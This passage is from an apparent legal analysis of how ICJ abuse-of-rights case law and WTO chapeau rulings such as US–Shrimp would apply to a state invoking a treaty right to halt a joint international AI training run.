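Under the judgment, the host's objection stops a building from becoming an embassy only if the objection is timely and neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. By analogy, an arbitrary halt might have no legal effect, and the other members could restart the run without waiting for the 90 days to end. No court has held this, and members who restarted a run on their own reading of the law would be taking a serious risk, because the warning might be genuine.

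The judgment would help the eight less on procedure. Equatorial Guinea argued that France could object only under rules it had published in advance or in coordination with the embassy. The Court answered that the convention contained no such conditions and that a host may choose how to object. On that reasoning, refusing a joint technical review would be unlawful in itself only if the project's treaty required one; otherwise, the refusal would count only as evidence about the halt.

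Negotiators who wanted to protect the halting state further could borrow wording from the same convention, which lets a host state reject a proposed ambassador without giving reasons. This would make a halt harder to challenge, since the eight could no longer cite a thin two-page statement against the government. It would probably still not permit a halt in bad faith, because permission to withhold reasons does not remove the limits on which reasons a state may act on.

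### The test of 2023

The ICJ gave its clearest account of abuse of rights in a dispute between Iran and the United States. The two countries had signed a Treaty of Amity in 1955 that protected each other's companies and trade. From 1996 the United States let victims of attacks it blamed on Iran sue the Iranian state in American courts. A 2002 law helped the winners collect their damages, and courts applied it to the property of Iranian companies. In 2012 President Obama froze the assets of Iran's government and financial institutions. Iran sued the United States under the treaty in 2016.

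In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the United States defended itself partly by accusing Iran of abusing its treaty rights. It argued first that Iran was stretching a commercial and consular agreement to matters neither country had meant it to cover. The Court replied that this amounted to claiming that the dispute fell outside the treaty, a question it could settle by interpreting the treaty. This reasoning is consistent with Schwarzenberger's argument that most alleged abuses disappear once a court applies the ordinary rule to the true facts.

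The other American argument was that Iran was invoking the treaty only to avoid paying the victims. The Court recalled the 1926 rule on the burden of proof, then said the United States would need "compelling evidence" that Iran was using its treaty rights for "purposes other than" the ones they were created to serve, and that this use harmed the United States.

This is essentially the improper-purpose form of abuse, with a requirement of harm and a high standard of proof. It does not include spite or a loss out of proportion to the benefit.

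The Court rejected the defence in one sentence, holding that the United States had not shown what the defence required, and gave no detailed reasons. Its later findings suggest why. It found that American courts had taken the property of Iranian companies to satisfy judgments in cases the companies could not take part in, over events in which they did not appear to have been involved. A commercial treaty is meant to protect companies from such treatment. Iran may well have hoped to avoid the cost of compensating victims, but it was still using the rights for their intended purpose. The Court went on to find that the United States had committed several breaches and owed Iran compensation, although the Court had no jurisdiction over some of the claims about Iran's central bank.

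If this explanation is correct, a state does not abuse a right merely because it also gains something it should not. That would protect a government that halted a run out of real fear and was also pleased to see its own developer catch up. It is less clear how the test applies to a government with two equally strong motives. The United States had alleged that avoiding payment was Iran's sole purpose, so the judges did not need to decide how strong an improper purpose must be when the state also has a proper one. Taylor's question from the previous section, whether the state would have acted the same way without the improper reason, would be a sensible test for such cases.

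The judgment also suggests that the ICJ takes abuse of rights more seriously than unclean hands, which the United States had raised as a separate defence. The Court remarked that it had never recognised unclean hands as customary law or as a general principle. It attached no such warning to abuse of rights and went straight to its own case law and a test. But it held only that it could not accept the abuse of rights defence unless the United States met that test, which does not commit it to accepting the defence if the test is met.

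### No obligation where none exists

The ICJ stated its main objection in 1988, in *Border and Transborder Armed Actions*. Nicaragua had sued Honduras, alleging that armed groups were operating from Honduran territory. Honduras complained that suing during regional peace talks was bad faith. The Court replied that good faith is a basic principle of international law, but "is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". Nicaragua had no existing duty to delay its case, so good faith did not require it to wait. Ten years later, in *Cameroon v. Nigeria*, Nigeria complained that Cameroon had accepted the Court's jurisdiction and then sued within weeks without warning. The Court repeated the 1988 rule and found that Cameroon had no duty to warn Nigeria.

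The rule could defeat the case against the example halt, because the eight must name an obligation that the halting state broke. If the treaty lets any member suspend training and nowhere obliges it to keep the run going, then on the ICJ's reasoning an appeal to good faith is not enough.

Ukraine faced this difficulty after Russia invaded in February 2022. Russia had justified the attack partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in its eastern regions. Ukraine called the accusation a pretext and used the Genocide Convention's compromissory clause to bring a case before the Court. It complained that Russia had abused the convention by invoking it falsely. Drummond, in *Introductory Note to Allegations of Genocide*, observes that no earlier case under the convention was like this one, since Ukraine did not accuse Russia of committing genocide.

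By twelve votes to four, the ICJ held that it had no jurisdiction over this part of the case. Even assuming that Ukraine's account was true, the judges could not see which obligation Russia had broken, because the relevant articles require states to prevent and punish genocide, and Ukraine was not complaining that Russia had failed to prevent one. The judges accepted that it is contrary to good faith to invoke a treaty over a situation that clearly does not exist, or to deliberately misread it to create an excuse. A court will dismiss any argument that rests on such an invocation, but the invocation is not "by itself" a breach of the treaty. Whether Russia could lawfully invade depended on the rules about the use of force, which are not in the Genocide Convention.

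Ukraine did keep one part of its claim, the request for a declaration that there was no credible evidence that it had committed genocide. The eight could similarly ask a tribunal to declare that the joint run had posed no serious danger. Such a declaration would not make the halt a breach under every wording of the clause, but it would remove the government's public justification for it.

Two of the four dissenters, Judges Sebutinde and Robinson, argued that the duty to act in good faith is an integral part of every treaty obligation, so a state that abuses an obligation also breaches it. Lo Giacco agrees that the majority was too narrow and calls the ruling a missed opportunity. In her view, the doctrine should apply wherever a treaty lets states choose how to carry out a broad duty, because this freedom makes abuse possible.

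This argument has force because Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would achieve little if a state could perform its duties in bad faith without consequences. But the majority had a practical reason for caution. If falsely invoking a treaty always breached it, a state could bring a dispute about a war before the Court under almost any treaty its enemy had cited. Russia had agreed to let the ICJ decide disputes about genocide, but not whether the invasion was lawful.

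### Obligations around a halt right

A halt right differs from the provisions that Ukraine relied on. Russia argued that nobody could abuse rights under the Genocide Convention because the convention contains only obligations. A halt right is plainly a right, and it would normally belong to a treaty that also obliged its members to supply money and computing power, carry out the project's decisions and cooperate with one another. The 1988 rule does not prevent a tribunal from applying good faith to obligations that already exist. The eight would be asking the tribunal only to decide how far the halt right excuses a member from the duties it accepted, not to invent a duty to keep the project going.

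The Upper Silesia judgment supports this approach. Germany had the right to sell its property, but the Permanent Court accepted that misusing that right could make a sale a breach of the treaty. The ICJ quoted that passage in 2018 and relied on it again in 2023, and the Ukraine judgment does not overrule it. The decisions are compatible if misuse is a breach only when it defeats an obligation in the same treaty. A sale intended to strip the territory of property would have deprived Poland of what the treaty had promised it, whereas a false accusation of genocide, however cynical, did not stop anyone from preventing or punishing genocide.

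The order in which the eight present their arguments could therefore decide the case. If they begin by alleging an abuse of the halt right, they risk the answer Ukraine received. They would do better to begin with a plain breach, such as a failure to supply promised computing power for 90 days. The halting state would then have to rely on the halt clause as its defence, and the eight could argue that it was invoking the clause abusively. The 2024 judgment would help them, because a court dismisses arguments that rest on an abusive invocation, which would leave the state with no excuse for the breach.

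Like Schwarzenberger's approach, this works only for a risk-based or self-judging clause. Under the unconditional clause, the eight would have to rely instead on the 2020 rule about discretionary powers.

The halting state could reasonably reply that a right to stop the project must suspend the duty to run it, or the right would be worthless. On this view, there is no duty left to breach during a halt, so the 1988 rule applies. But only a valid halt suspends the duty, and the parties disagree about whether this one was valid. In 2020 the ICJ asked whether France had objected in time and without being arbitrary before it concluded that the building was not an embassy. A tribunal could likewise decide whether a halt was valid before deciding whether it suspended the duty.

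The reply would be more convincing under a treaty that imposed few duties on its members, where the eight would be in much the same position as Ukraine.

### The example halt under the 2023 test

In its case against the United States, Iran argued that abuse of rights had never succeeded as a defence in a dispute between states. The Court did not rule on that claim, but the claim is consistent with Paulsson's finding in 2020 and with the cases up to mid-2024. In June 2024, Lo Giacco described proof of bad faith before the ICJ as "an almost insurmountable stumbling block". The record is weaker evidence than it first appears, because there are few cases and several were decided on other grounds. France, for example, might have proved abuse if it had needed to. Still, the eight could not cite an earlier case that a state had won on this ground.

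The ICJ's 2023 test was for a defence, whereas the eight would be bringing a claim. If a tribunal used the same test, the eight could easily prove detriment, because they lost $1.8 billion. The ICJ did not suggest that a court must weigh the harm against the benefit of using the right, so the tribunal would not have to put a value on the disaster that the halt might have averted.

To prove an improper purpose, the eight would need the tribunal to accept that the halt right exists to keep the project under its members' control. Helping a national company would then be a purpose "other than" the one for which the members created the right. The eight would also have to show that helping the company was the government's real aim. The 90 days its developer gained may not be enough to show this, because Iran also stood to gain from its lawsuit and the judges did not treat that as enough.

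The eight have less direct evidence of purpose than France had in the embassy case. France could show that the claim that the building was an embassy came one day after a police search, and it had a letter from a head of state that seemed to admit the motive. The ICJ never decided whether even this evidence established an abuse of rights. The eight have only the halting government's conduct, which is consistent with either an honest fear or a commercial motive.

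A court that took the word "compelling" seriously would therefore probably find the abuse unproved. A single document could change that outcome, such as a record showing that the government had let the national developer carry on after getting the same worrying test result.

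## The US–Shrimp ruling and its test for using an exception

Trade judges have been more willing than the ICJ to hold that a state misused a treaty right. In 1998 the United States lost a case over an import ban that protected sea turtles. The judges accepted that it was entitled to protect turtles and did not find that it was secretly shielding its own fishermen, but they ruled against it because of how it had used its right. If a tribunal judged a halt the same way, the eight complaining states might not need compelling evidence of motive, which they probably lack.

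### The import ban

Shrimp trawlers kill sea turtles that swim into their nets. A turtle excluder device, an escape hatch in the net, prevents most of these deaths. In 1987 the United States issued rules requiring its own trawlers to use the devices, or to keep their tows short, wherever many turtles were dying. Two years later Congress passed a law known as Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught by methods that could harm turtles unless the American government had certified the exporting country. The law also told the State Department to start negotiating turtle agreements with other countries as soon as possible.

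At first the State Department applied the ban only to fourteen countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, and gave them three years to adjust. Environmental groups sued, and in December 1995 an American trade court ordered the government to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996. That October, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

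The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods. Article XI prohibits import bans. Article XX lists exceptions for purposes such as protecting public morals, health and natural resources, and its opening paragraph, the chapeau, limits how members may use them. A member may not apply a measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or to a "disguised restriction on international trade". *The Appellate Body Rulings in the Shrimp/Turtle Case* (Howse, 2002) reports that the United States did not openly dispute that its shrimp import ban breached Article XI, and relied entirely on the exceptions.

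The panel that first heard the case ruled against the United States, reasoning that the trading system would break down if every member made access to its market depend on other countries' conservation policies. The United States appealed, and the WTO Appellate Body rejected the panel's reasoning in *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998). It said the treaty rests on the assumption that members will preserve the trading system, but judges can't use that assumption to test individual measures. It added that most of the exceptions would be useless if a member could never attach policy conditions to imports.

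The eight would probably get the same answer if their only reason for calling the example halt abusive were that the project could not survive nine members halting it at will. Any halt right carries that danger, and the members accepted it when they created the right.

### First the right, then its use

The Appellate Body decides these cases in two steps. It first asks whether the measure fits one of the listed exceptions, and then whether the state applied it properly under the chapeau. The panel had begun with the chapeau. The Appellate Body thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to tell whether a state has misused an exception without first working out what the exception permits.

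The United States passed the first step. The exception for natural resources covers measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources" if the state also restricts production or consumption at home. The judges held that an endangered species is exhaustible, rejecting the complainants' argument that the word meant things like minerals. They found the ban reasonably related to saving turtles. They also found it even-handed in principle, because American trawlers had to follow similar rules.

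The United States then argued that its conservation goal also satisfied the second step, since discrimination that serves a legitimate goal cannot be unjustifiable. The judges rejected this argument because the chapeau would then have added no requirement to those already in the exception.

If the US–Shrimp test were applied to a halt right, the first step would be to check whether the state had met any conditions in the clause. A state that had met them would still have to defend how it used the right, and it could not do that by repeating that advanced AI is dangerous.

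The example halt also looks worse when compared with the American measure. The United States had regulated its own trawlers two years before it passed the law on foreign shrimp, and it still lost the case. The halting state stopped the joint run without restricting its own developer.

### Good faith and the moving line

Paragraphs 156 to 160 of the 1998 report explain the purpose of the chapeau, and lawyers who support a ban on abuse of rights rely heavily on them. According to paragraph 156, a member that misuses an exception destroys the rights of the other members and, in a serious case, makes its own obligation optional. The paragraph also describes the opposite danger, that judges who police exceptions too strictly make the right to use them illusory.

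The ruling's next paragraph describes the negotiations of 1946. The first American draft of the exceptions had no conditions. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg warned that countries often misused health rules to protect their industries indirectly, and the United Kingdom proposed adding conditions "in order to prevent abuse of the exceptions". The other negotiators broadly agreed.

In paragraph 158 the judges called the chapeau "but one expression of the principle of good faith", a general principle that "controls the exercise of rights by states". They described abuse of rights (*abus de droit*) as one application of that principle. Quoting Bin Cheng's 1953 book, they said that a state using a right in an area covered by a treaty obligation must do so "bona fide, that is to say, reasonably". A member that abuses its right violates both its own obligation and the other members' rights.

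The US–Shrimp ruling offers an answer to the ICJ's objection that good faith cannot create an obligation where none exists. The appeal judges cited the 1988 judgment containing that objection as an authority, and their ruling is consistent with it. Article XI already obliged the United States not to ban imports, and the United States lost its excuse for the ban by misusing the exception. The ruling therefore supports starting the case against the halt with a plain breach, such as a failure to supply computing power.

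Paragraph 159 describes the judges' task as finding a "line of equilibrium" between one member's right to use an exception and the other members' rights, so that neither cancels out the other. The line moves with the type of measure and the facts of the case. A tribunal that took this approach might accept a two-day halt after an alarming test but reject a 90-day halt on the same evidence. Garibaldi's complaint about uncertainty also applies to this approach, because the line moves.

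The judges in US–Shrimp never compared the value of the turtles with the value of the lost trade, although the word "equilibrium" suggests weighing one side's gains against the other's losses. Howse points this out in defending the ruling. In a critical 2015 article, *The Chapeau of the General Exceptions in the WTO GATT and GATS*, Bartels recommends dropping the metaphor because it misleads. On their reading, a tribunal would not have to assign a value to the catastrophe that the halt might have averted.

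Under paragraph 160, a member can misuse an exception through the detailed rules it writes or by unfairly applying a rule that looks fair. The judges added that the chapeau imposes both substantive and procedural requirements.

### The conduct that lost the case

Uneven American diplomacy counted heavily against the ban. The United States had negotiated a turtle convention with countries in its own region. It proposed talks to the four complainants only after those negotiations ended in September 1996, months after the ban began to apply to those countries. Even then, the governments apparently did little more than exchange documents. Section 609 itself required the State Department to negotiate with all the countries concerned. The regional convention also showed that cooperation was possible, so the United States had a reasonable alternative to a unilateral ban.

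The deadlines were also unequal, with three years to adapt for the fourteen countries near the United States and four months for everyone else. The State Department did not publish the worldwide guidelines until 19 April 1996, twelve days before they took effect. The United States argued that later countries needed less time because the devices had improved since the first countries adopted them. The judges were unconvinced, because better devices do not help a government pass new regulations or enforce them on a large fleet. India, for example, estimated that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The short deadline came from an American court, but the judges held the United States responsible for its courts as well as its officials. The government had also worked much harder to transfer the technology to the first fourteen countries.

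When deciding whether to certify a country, American officials in practice looked only for a programme essentially the same as the American one, without asking whether it suited local conditions. They even kept out shrimp caught with proper excluder devices if the country of origin had no certificate. The judges found this hard to reconcile with saving turtles. It suggested to them that the ban, as applied, was aimed more at getting other governments to copy American rules. They inferred this purpose from conduct, much as Taylor recommends, but did not accuse the United States of bad faith.

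The remaining fault was the certification procedure. A country applying for a certificate had no formal opportunity to answer objections and no right of appeal. Officials sent no notice or written reasons for a refusal, so a government could learn of it only by checking whether its country was missing from a published list. Australia, Pakistan and Tunisia were among the countries refused.

The WTO Appellate Body concluded that the differences in treatment, taken together, were unjustifiable discrimination, and that the rigid standard and poor procedure also made the discrimination arbitrary. Having found this discrimination, it did not decide whether the ban was a disguised restriction on trade, the part of the chapeau closest to a ban on pretexts. The United States therefore lost without a ruling on whether its real aim was to protect turtles.

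### Why the revised ban passed

The United States kept Section 609 and the import ban, but in July 1999 it issued new guidelines. A country could get a certificate without requiring excluder devices if it showed that its own programme protected turtles about as well. Officials had to consider differences in fishing conditions. If they expected to refuse a country, they had to tell it why, suggest what it could do to qualify, and consider any further information it sent. Howse and Neven, in *US – Shrimp*, note that the guidelines also let officials approve single shipments from countries without a certificate.

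The United States also changed its diplomacy. On 14 October 1998, two days after the date on the appeal report, the State Department sent a list of possible elements for a regional convention to governments around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia. The United States then took part in meetings in Malaysia and Australia, and in July 2000 the governments adopted a memorandum on protecting turtles.

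Malaysia was the only one of the four complainants to challenge the revised measure. It argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could ban imports. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument in its second report titled *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (2001), because any negotiating partner would hold "in effect, a veto" over whether the United States could comply with its obligations. The United States only had to put comparable effort and resources into each set of negotiations. The Appellate Body also accepted the requirement that other countries' programs be comparable in effectiveness to the US program, since it left those countries free to choose their own methods.

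The compliance panel that first heard Malaysia's complaint suggested that the United States should do more than others because of its scientific and diplomatic resources. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed and said that good faith applies to all members equally. In a project like MacAskill's, a tribunal following that view would hold the United States, with 52% of the votes, to the same standard as the Netherlands.

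The ban remained justified only as long as the United States kept making serious efforts to reach an agreement. Still, the United States was able to keep the ban by using its right more fairly. A halting state could try something similar during the 90 days by pausing its own developer or agreeing to the joint review. That would make the rest of the halt easier to defend, though it would not undo the losses the state had already caused.

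### Four questions for a halt

The two shrimp rulings suggest four questions about the example halt:

1. Did the state consult the other members before the halt, or as soon afterwards as it could?
2. Did it treat like cases alike, including its own developer?
3. Did it consider less damaging alternatives?
4. Did it give the other members a fair procedure?

A duty to consult is compatible with an emergency power because consultation does not require consent. Under the 2001 report, a state does not have to obtain agreement before it acts, and a halt right exists so that a state can act without agreement. A government that had no time to talk before the halt could talk during it. The halting state had 90 days to do so and refused a joint technical review throughout.

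The halting state's refusal may matter less than it seems to, because the state refused all eight members equally and Howse denies that the chapeau contains a general duty to negotiate. On his reading, the United States was at fault for negotiating seriously with some countries and not others, and it might have passed the test if it had negotiated with none.

But Howse goes too far in adding that the second ruling does not discuss negotiation. The judges examined the American efforts to negotiate in detail and made their approval depend on those efforts continuing. His main point is still sound, because they compared those efforts with the earlier ones in the Americas. As under the ICJ's 2020 judgment, the refused review would matter mainly as evidence.

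The second question is the most dangerous for the halting state. Under the chapeau, judges can compare a state's treatment of others with its treatment of itself, so they could compare how it treats the joint run with how it treats its national developer's run. This comparison applies only where "the same conditions prevail". Bartels would define those conditions by the risk the measure is meant to address, so a danger specific to the joint run's training method would justify treating the two runs differently.

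Suppose the government never tested its own developer's model. The 1998 report found discrimination partly because the United States had not allowed any inquiry into whether its programme suited conditions in other countries. By analogy, failing to check whether the two runs shared a danger would count against the government. Bartels objects that whether conditions are the same is a question of fact, which the state has no duty to investigate. If he is right, a government that correctly guessed that its own developer's run did not share the danger would not be guilty of discrimination on this ground, even if it had been careless.

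For the third question, the eight could again point to a ten-day halt with a joint review. An example from the project's own history would be stronger, because the judges in 1998 relied on a convention that the United States had already negotiated. If members had once dealt with a similar warning in a week, the halting state would have to explain why it needed 90 days this time.

The alternative would have to protect people equally well. Howse reads the 2001 report as saying that a state need not give up any part of its environmental goal to accommodate others. A government could likewise reject a shorter halt if its testers needed three months to find the fault, but not merely because its developer needed that time to catch up.

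The halting state followed better procedure than the United States had in 1998. Still, it gave the others only two pages of reasons and did not let them see the evidence or respond to it. How much these shortcomings matter depends partly on the treaty, because the shrimp judges drew on a separate GATT article requiring fair administration of trade rules. They were also reviewing a routine certification system, whose officials had plenty of time to write to applicants. Bartels argues that "arbitrary" discrimination means only discrimination without a rationale and does not cover unfair procedure.

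An honest government could satisfy all four questions without great difficulty. It could stop the joint run at once, tell the other members within a day, and pause its own developer's run until that model had taken the same test. It could then let a few cleared experts from the other states examine the result, and end the halt once they had found and fixed the problem. The later steps would not delay the initial stop. The hardest step would be pausing the national developer's run, which a government acting on a pretext would be especially reluctant to do.

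### The missing chapeau

The obvious objection to using this test for AI is that the United States lost under a written rule about discrimination. None of the three halt clauses contains such a rule, and the rest of an AI treaty may not either. The halting state could also argue from the 1946 history that the United Kingdom would not have needed to add conditions to the American draft if good faith already prevented abuse of the exceptions. Negotiators who wrote only "any member may suspend training" presumably knew how to add a condition if they wanted one.

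The appeal judges called the chapeau only one expression of the wider principle of good faith. Drafters often spell out rules that would apply anyway, because a written rule is easier to enforce. The 1946 negotiators may also have wanted to ban certain kinds of discrimination, which is a more specific rule than good faith. The history therefore does not show that an exception without conditions would have had no limits.

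The eight have a better reply in an arbitration from 1910. A treaty let American fishermen fish in British waters but did not mention whether Britain could regulate the fishing. The tribunal held that it could, but only reasonably and in good faith. The rules had to be "equitable and fair as between local and American fishermen", and could not be framed to give the local fishermen an unfair advantage. Bartels points out that Cheng discussed this case just before the passage that the shrimp judges borrowed. The tribunal reached a similar rule without a chapeau to apply, and that rule fits the case of a government favouring its national developer very well.

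The fishing case differs from a halt because Britain was using its ordinary power to govern its own waters, and the treaty limited that power. A halt right comes from the AI agreement itself, so the halting state could argue that the clause completely states what the members agreed. But it would be odd to put fewer limits on a power that eight other governments granted than on a state's power over its own waters.

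Another objection is that the passage on abuse of rights did not decide the shrimp case. Right after it, the judges said that their task was to interpret the chapeau, with general principles of law as additional guidance. Their reasoning fits that description, since every finding against the United States rests on the chapeau's own words. The case is therefore weak authority for a free-standing ban on abuse of rights.

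The judges had a particular reason for returning to the text, however. Howse quotes the WTO's dispute rules, which bar rulings from adding to members' rights and obligations, so the judges could not have enforced a separate ban on abuse even if they had believed in one. Their method also suits a tribunal that has only a halt clause to interpret, because good faith can guide its reading of that clause. But the method is hard to apply if the clause says only that a state "may" call a halt, because it then has no word like "unjustifiable" to give judges a basis for examining the state's reasons.

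The ICJ's 2020 judgment on the mansion in Paris suggests that the limit on arbitrary use would apply even without a chapeau. The ban on discrimination, however, came from an article of the convention. If an AI treaty had no such article, unequal treatment of the two runs would not in itself be a breach, but the eight could still use it to show that the halt was arbitrary. The Court also gave France freedom over procedure, which weakens the questions about consultation and procedure. The questions about like cases and alternatives would be least affected.

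### Reasons for an exemption

Bartels doubts that the shrimp case was about abuse in the usual sense. In its narrowest and least disputed meaning, he writes, abuse of rights requires an improper purpose, and nobody found one in 1998. He allows that lawyers sometimes use the term more broadly, for example when a state treats foreigners arbitrarily. But he considers it "at best an open question" whether they should use it for arbitrary treatment of another state that involves no bad faith. He also argues that if the broad meaning is correct, it covers all the conditions in Article XX and does not explain what is special about the chapeau. A tribunal that follows the ICJ's 2023 test, which requires an improper purpose, is therefore likely to give the shrimp case limited weight on abuse.

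Later trade rulings depend less on the idea of abuse. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007), Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres to combat malaria and dengue fever, but exempted tyres from its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur. As Bartels recounts, the Appellate Body held that discrimination is arbitrary or unjustifiable if the reason for it has no rational connection to the measure's goal, or works against it. Brazil lost because its reason for the exemption, its membership of Mercosur, had nothing to do with disease.

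This test fits the example halt. The eight would ask why the government exempted its own developer, and the government would need a reason connected with safety. A training method used only in the joint run would qualify, but a wish to help a national company or a defence contract that depended on the developer's model would not. The eight would not have to prove the government's hidden motives, because a reason unrelated to safety would fail even if it were sincere.

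The halting state might answer that the project had approved its developer's run, so the treaty itself allowed the two runs to be treated differently. Brazil made a similar argument based on the GATT's recognition of the right to form a customs union, and the judges rejected it. The approval also came before the worrying test result. It shows that the national run was acceptable on the evidence available then, but does not explain why the government left the run alone after the warning.

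Bartels thinks the tyres test is too strict, because an exemption usually serves a purpose other than the rule's main goal and often conflicts with that goal. He prefers part of the approach in *EC–Seal Products* (2014), where the European Union had banned seal products on moral grounds but exempted those from traditional indigenous hunts. The judges said that the link between the discrimination and the measure's goal was one of the most important factors but not the only one, and they considered how far the exemption actually helped Inuit communities. But they also faulted the EU for failing to show how the exemption fitted its concern for seal welfare. Bartels finds these two lines of reasoning inconsistent.

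Under his more lenient version, a tribunal could accept a legitimate reason for the halt that is unrelated to safety, perhaps one recognised elsewhere in the treaty or in international standards. Protecting the livelihoods of indigenous hunters is such a reason. Giving a national developer 90 days to catch up with a project that its own government had joined would be much harder to present as legitimate.

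The seal ruling also shows why the eight would want a written rule on discrimination. The judges criticised the EU for what it had failed to demonstrate, so the burden was on the party that made the exemption to justify it. The ICJ puts the burden on the complaining state. Since the halting state holds most of the evidence, a rule that made it justify the difference between the two runs could decide the case. Negotiators could borrow from the chapeau and provide that no member may use its halt right to discriminate unjustifiably between the joint project and comparable work in its own territory.

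## Clauses that let a state judge the danger for itself

Under a self-judging clause, a member may halt a run whenever the member itself "considers" that the run poses a serious danger. The halting state's own opinion might then settle the matter, in which case a rule against discrimination would not help the eight complaining states much.

Governments and lawyers disagree about how far a tribunal may review a state's judgment under such wording. On the strictest view, the state's judgment is final, so the eight would lose as soon as the government declared that it had considered the run dangerous. A middle view lets a tribunal check only good faith, meaning whether the government really believed the run was dangerous and used the right for its proper purpose. The most demanding view lets a tribunal review the facts, so judges would hear experts on the test result and decide whether it justified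 alarm.

The main argument for treating the state's judgment as final is that the self-judging words would otherwise be pointless, since negotiators who wanted a tribunal to decide could have left them out. But the words still have an effect if a tribunal checks only good faith, because they protect a government that is honestly mistaken about the danger. Whether the government really considered the run dangerous is also a question of fact, so a tribunal that examines it is applying the clause as written.

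### The Borrel file

The ICJ dealt with a clause of this kind in *Djibouti v. France*. A 1986 convention required the two countries to give each other "the widest measure" of help in criminal cases. Under Article 2(c), either could refuse a request if it "considers" that helping is likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

In November 2004 Djibouti asked France for its 35-volume file on the murder of Bernard Borrel. The French investigating judge, Sophie Clément, refused in February 2005 because the file contained documents from the intelligence services. The French ambassador told Djibouti only that France was "not in a position to comply". Djibouti learned the reasons in July 2007 from France's written defence in the case.

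In *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), the ICJ accepted that France had "a very considerable discretion" to refuse to send a case file, but held that its use was "still subject to the obligation of good faith" (para. 145). France's reasons therefore had to be among those the convention allowed. The court also checked that the proper authority under French law had made the decision. It upheld the refusal because protecting intelligence documents was an allowed reason. The court noted that Clément, the French investigating judge, had not explained why France couldn't send part of the file, but it did not hold this against France.

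France lost on a separate point, because Article 17 of the convention required reasons for any refusal and the ambassador's letter gave none. The Court said that even a bare reference to Article 2(c) would not have been enough. It held that France owed "some brief further explanation", partly because an explanation lets a state show its good faith. France kept its right to refuse despite this breach, because the convention did not make that right depend on giving reasons.

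The judgment supports the argument's second premise, since the word "considers" did not remove the limit of good faith. It is weaker authority than it seems against a state's claim that its own decision is final, because France made no such claim and its lawyers accepted that the power had limits. A halting state could therefore still ask a tribunal to decide that question after full argument. But the United States could not avoid the duty of good faith by pointing out that it never ratified the Vienna Convention, since neither France nor Djibouti was a party to it either.

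The example halt would probably pass this test. A worrying test result is a reason the clause allows, and two pages of explanation are more than France gave. If the project's treaty required reasons and a tribunal found two pages inadequate, the eight would win on that point, but the halt could still be lawful. Judges applying this test will rarely detect a pretext, because they examine only the stated reason.

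### Judge Keith's questions

Judge Kenneth Keith agreed with the outcome but thought the majority had examined Clément's reasons too lightly. In the *Declaration of Judge Keith* (2008), he called the Court's power of review "very limited". He said judges should ask whether the state used its power under the treaty for the purpose for which it was conferred, and whether the state took account of improper purposes or irrelevant factors.

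Clément's decision fell short on these questions. She had complained that Djibouti's own investigation looked like an abuse of process and that a Djiboutian official had ignored a witness summons, but neither complaint concerned French security. She had read the sensitive documents, only 25 of them and about 50 pages in all, but did not assess what harm their release would do. The defence minister had written that he did not oppose handing over part of the file, yet Clément did not discuss sending the rest of the file or suggest that Djibouti narrow its request. Keith concluded that she had not given proper regard to the convention's purpose of providing as much help as possible.

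He expected the objection that judges should defer to a state on its own security. He replied that these questions concern only the purpose of the treaty, not the state's assessment of the harm.

Keith's approach would work well for a halt. A tribunal could accept that the danger was for the government to judge and still ask whether officials had assessed this particular test result, and whether they had considered a shorter halt or a review by a few cleared experts. If the records showed that officials had also discussed the national developer's market share, they would have considered an irrelevant factor and perhaps acted for an improper purpose.

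Records of a government's reasons are hard to get. Keith could criticise Clément because she had written down her reasons with little thought that an international court might read them. A government that expects a lawsuit can have its lawyers write two pages that mention only safety.

In Keith's view, France did not have to hand over the file but still had to take a proper decision on the request. That remedy would also disappoint the eight, because a fresh decision about a halt would be useless once the 90 days are over. Keith would have refused Djibouti any positive remedy, largely because it had never questioned the ambassador's letter. The eight are in a better position on that point, since they asked for a joint review and the government refused.

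### Scientific whaling

In 2014 the ICJ examined a state's judgment much more closely. The whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to whatever limits on number and other conditions the government "thinks fit". Japan issued research permits after a moratorium on commercial whaling took effect for it in the 1980s. Its second Antarctic programme, begun in 2005, set annual targets of 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued, calling the research a guise for commercial whaling.

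In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, Japan first argued that judges could ask only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted a stricter test of whether the decision was objectively reasonable. The ICJ held that the purpose of killing whales "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It asked whether the whaling programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and looked to Japan for an explanation. It did not ask whether the aims were worthwhile or whether the programme was the best way to achieve them.

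Japan failed the test. It had not fully explained why it needed 850 minke whales a year, when the previous programme had taken at most about 440. Its plan required data on three species, but its ships caught no humpbacks and few fin whales, and Japan never revised the plan. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's aims. The programme had no end date, and its researchers worked little with others.

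The Court concluded that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, so it saw no need to decide whether the whaling was commercial. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* describes the issue as whether Japan had used a discretionary power for another purpose, which is the improper-purpose form of abuse. The majority answered much the same question, but said that its test did not depend on the intentions of individual officials.

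This test is the best one for the eight. A tribunal would accept the government's stated aim of preventing a loss of control, and ask whether the halt was a reasonable way to pursue it. The government would have to explain why it chose 90 days and what testing it did in that time. If it ran no further tests on the joint model, the halt, which produced two papers, would look much like a research programme. It would also have to explain why it let a comparable run continue and refused to work with the other members' experts. The halt would probably fail the test unless the danger came from a training method that only the joint run used.

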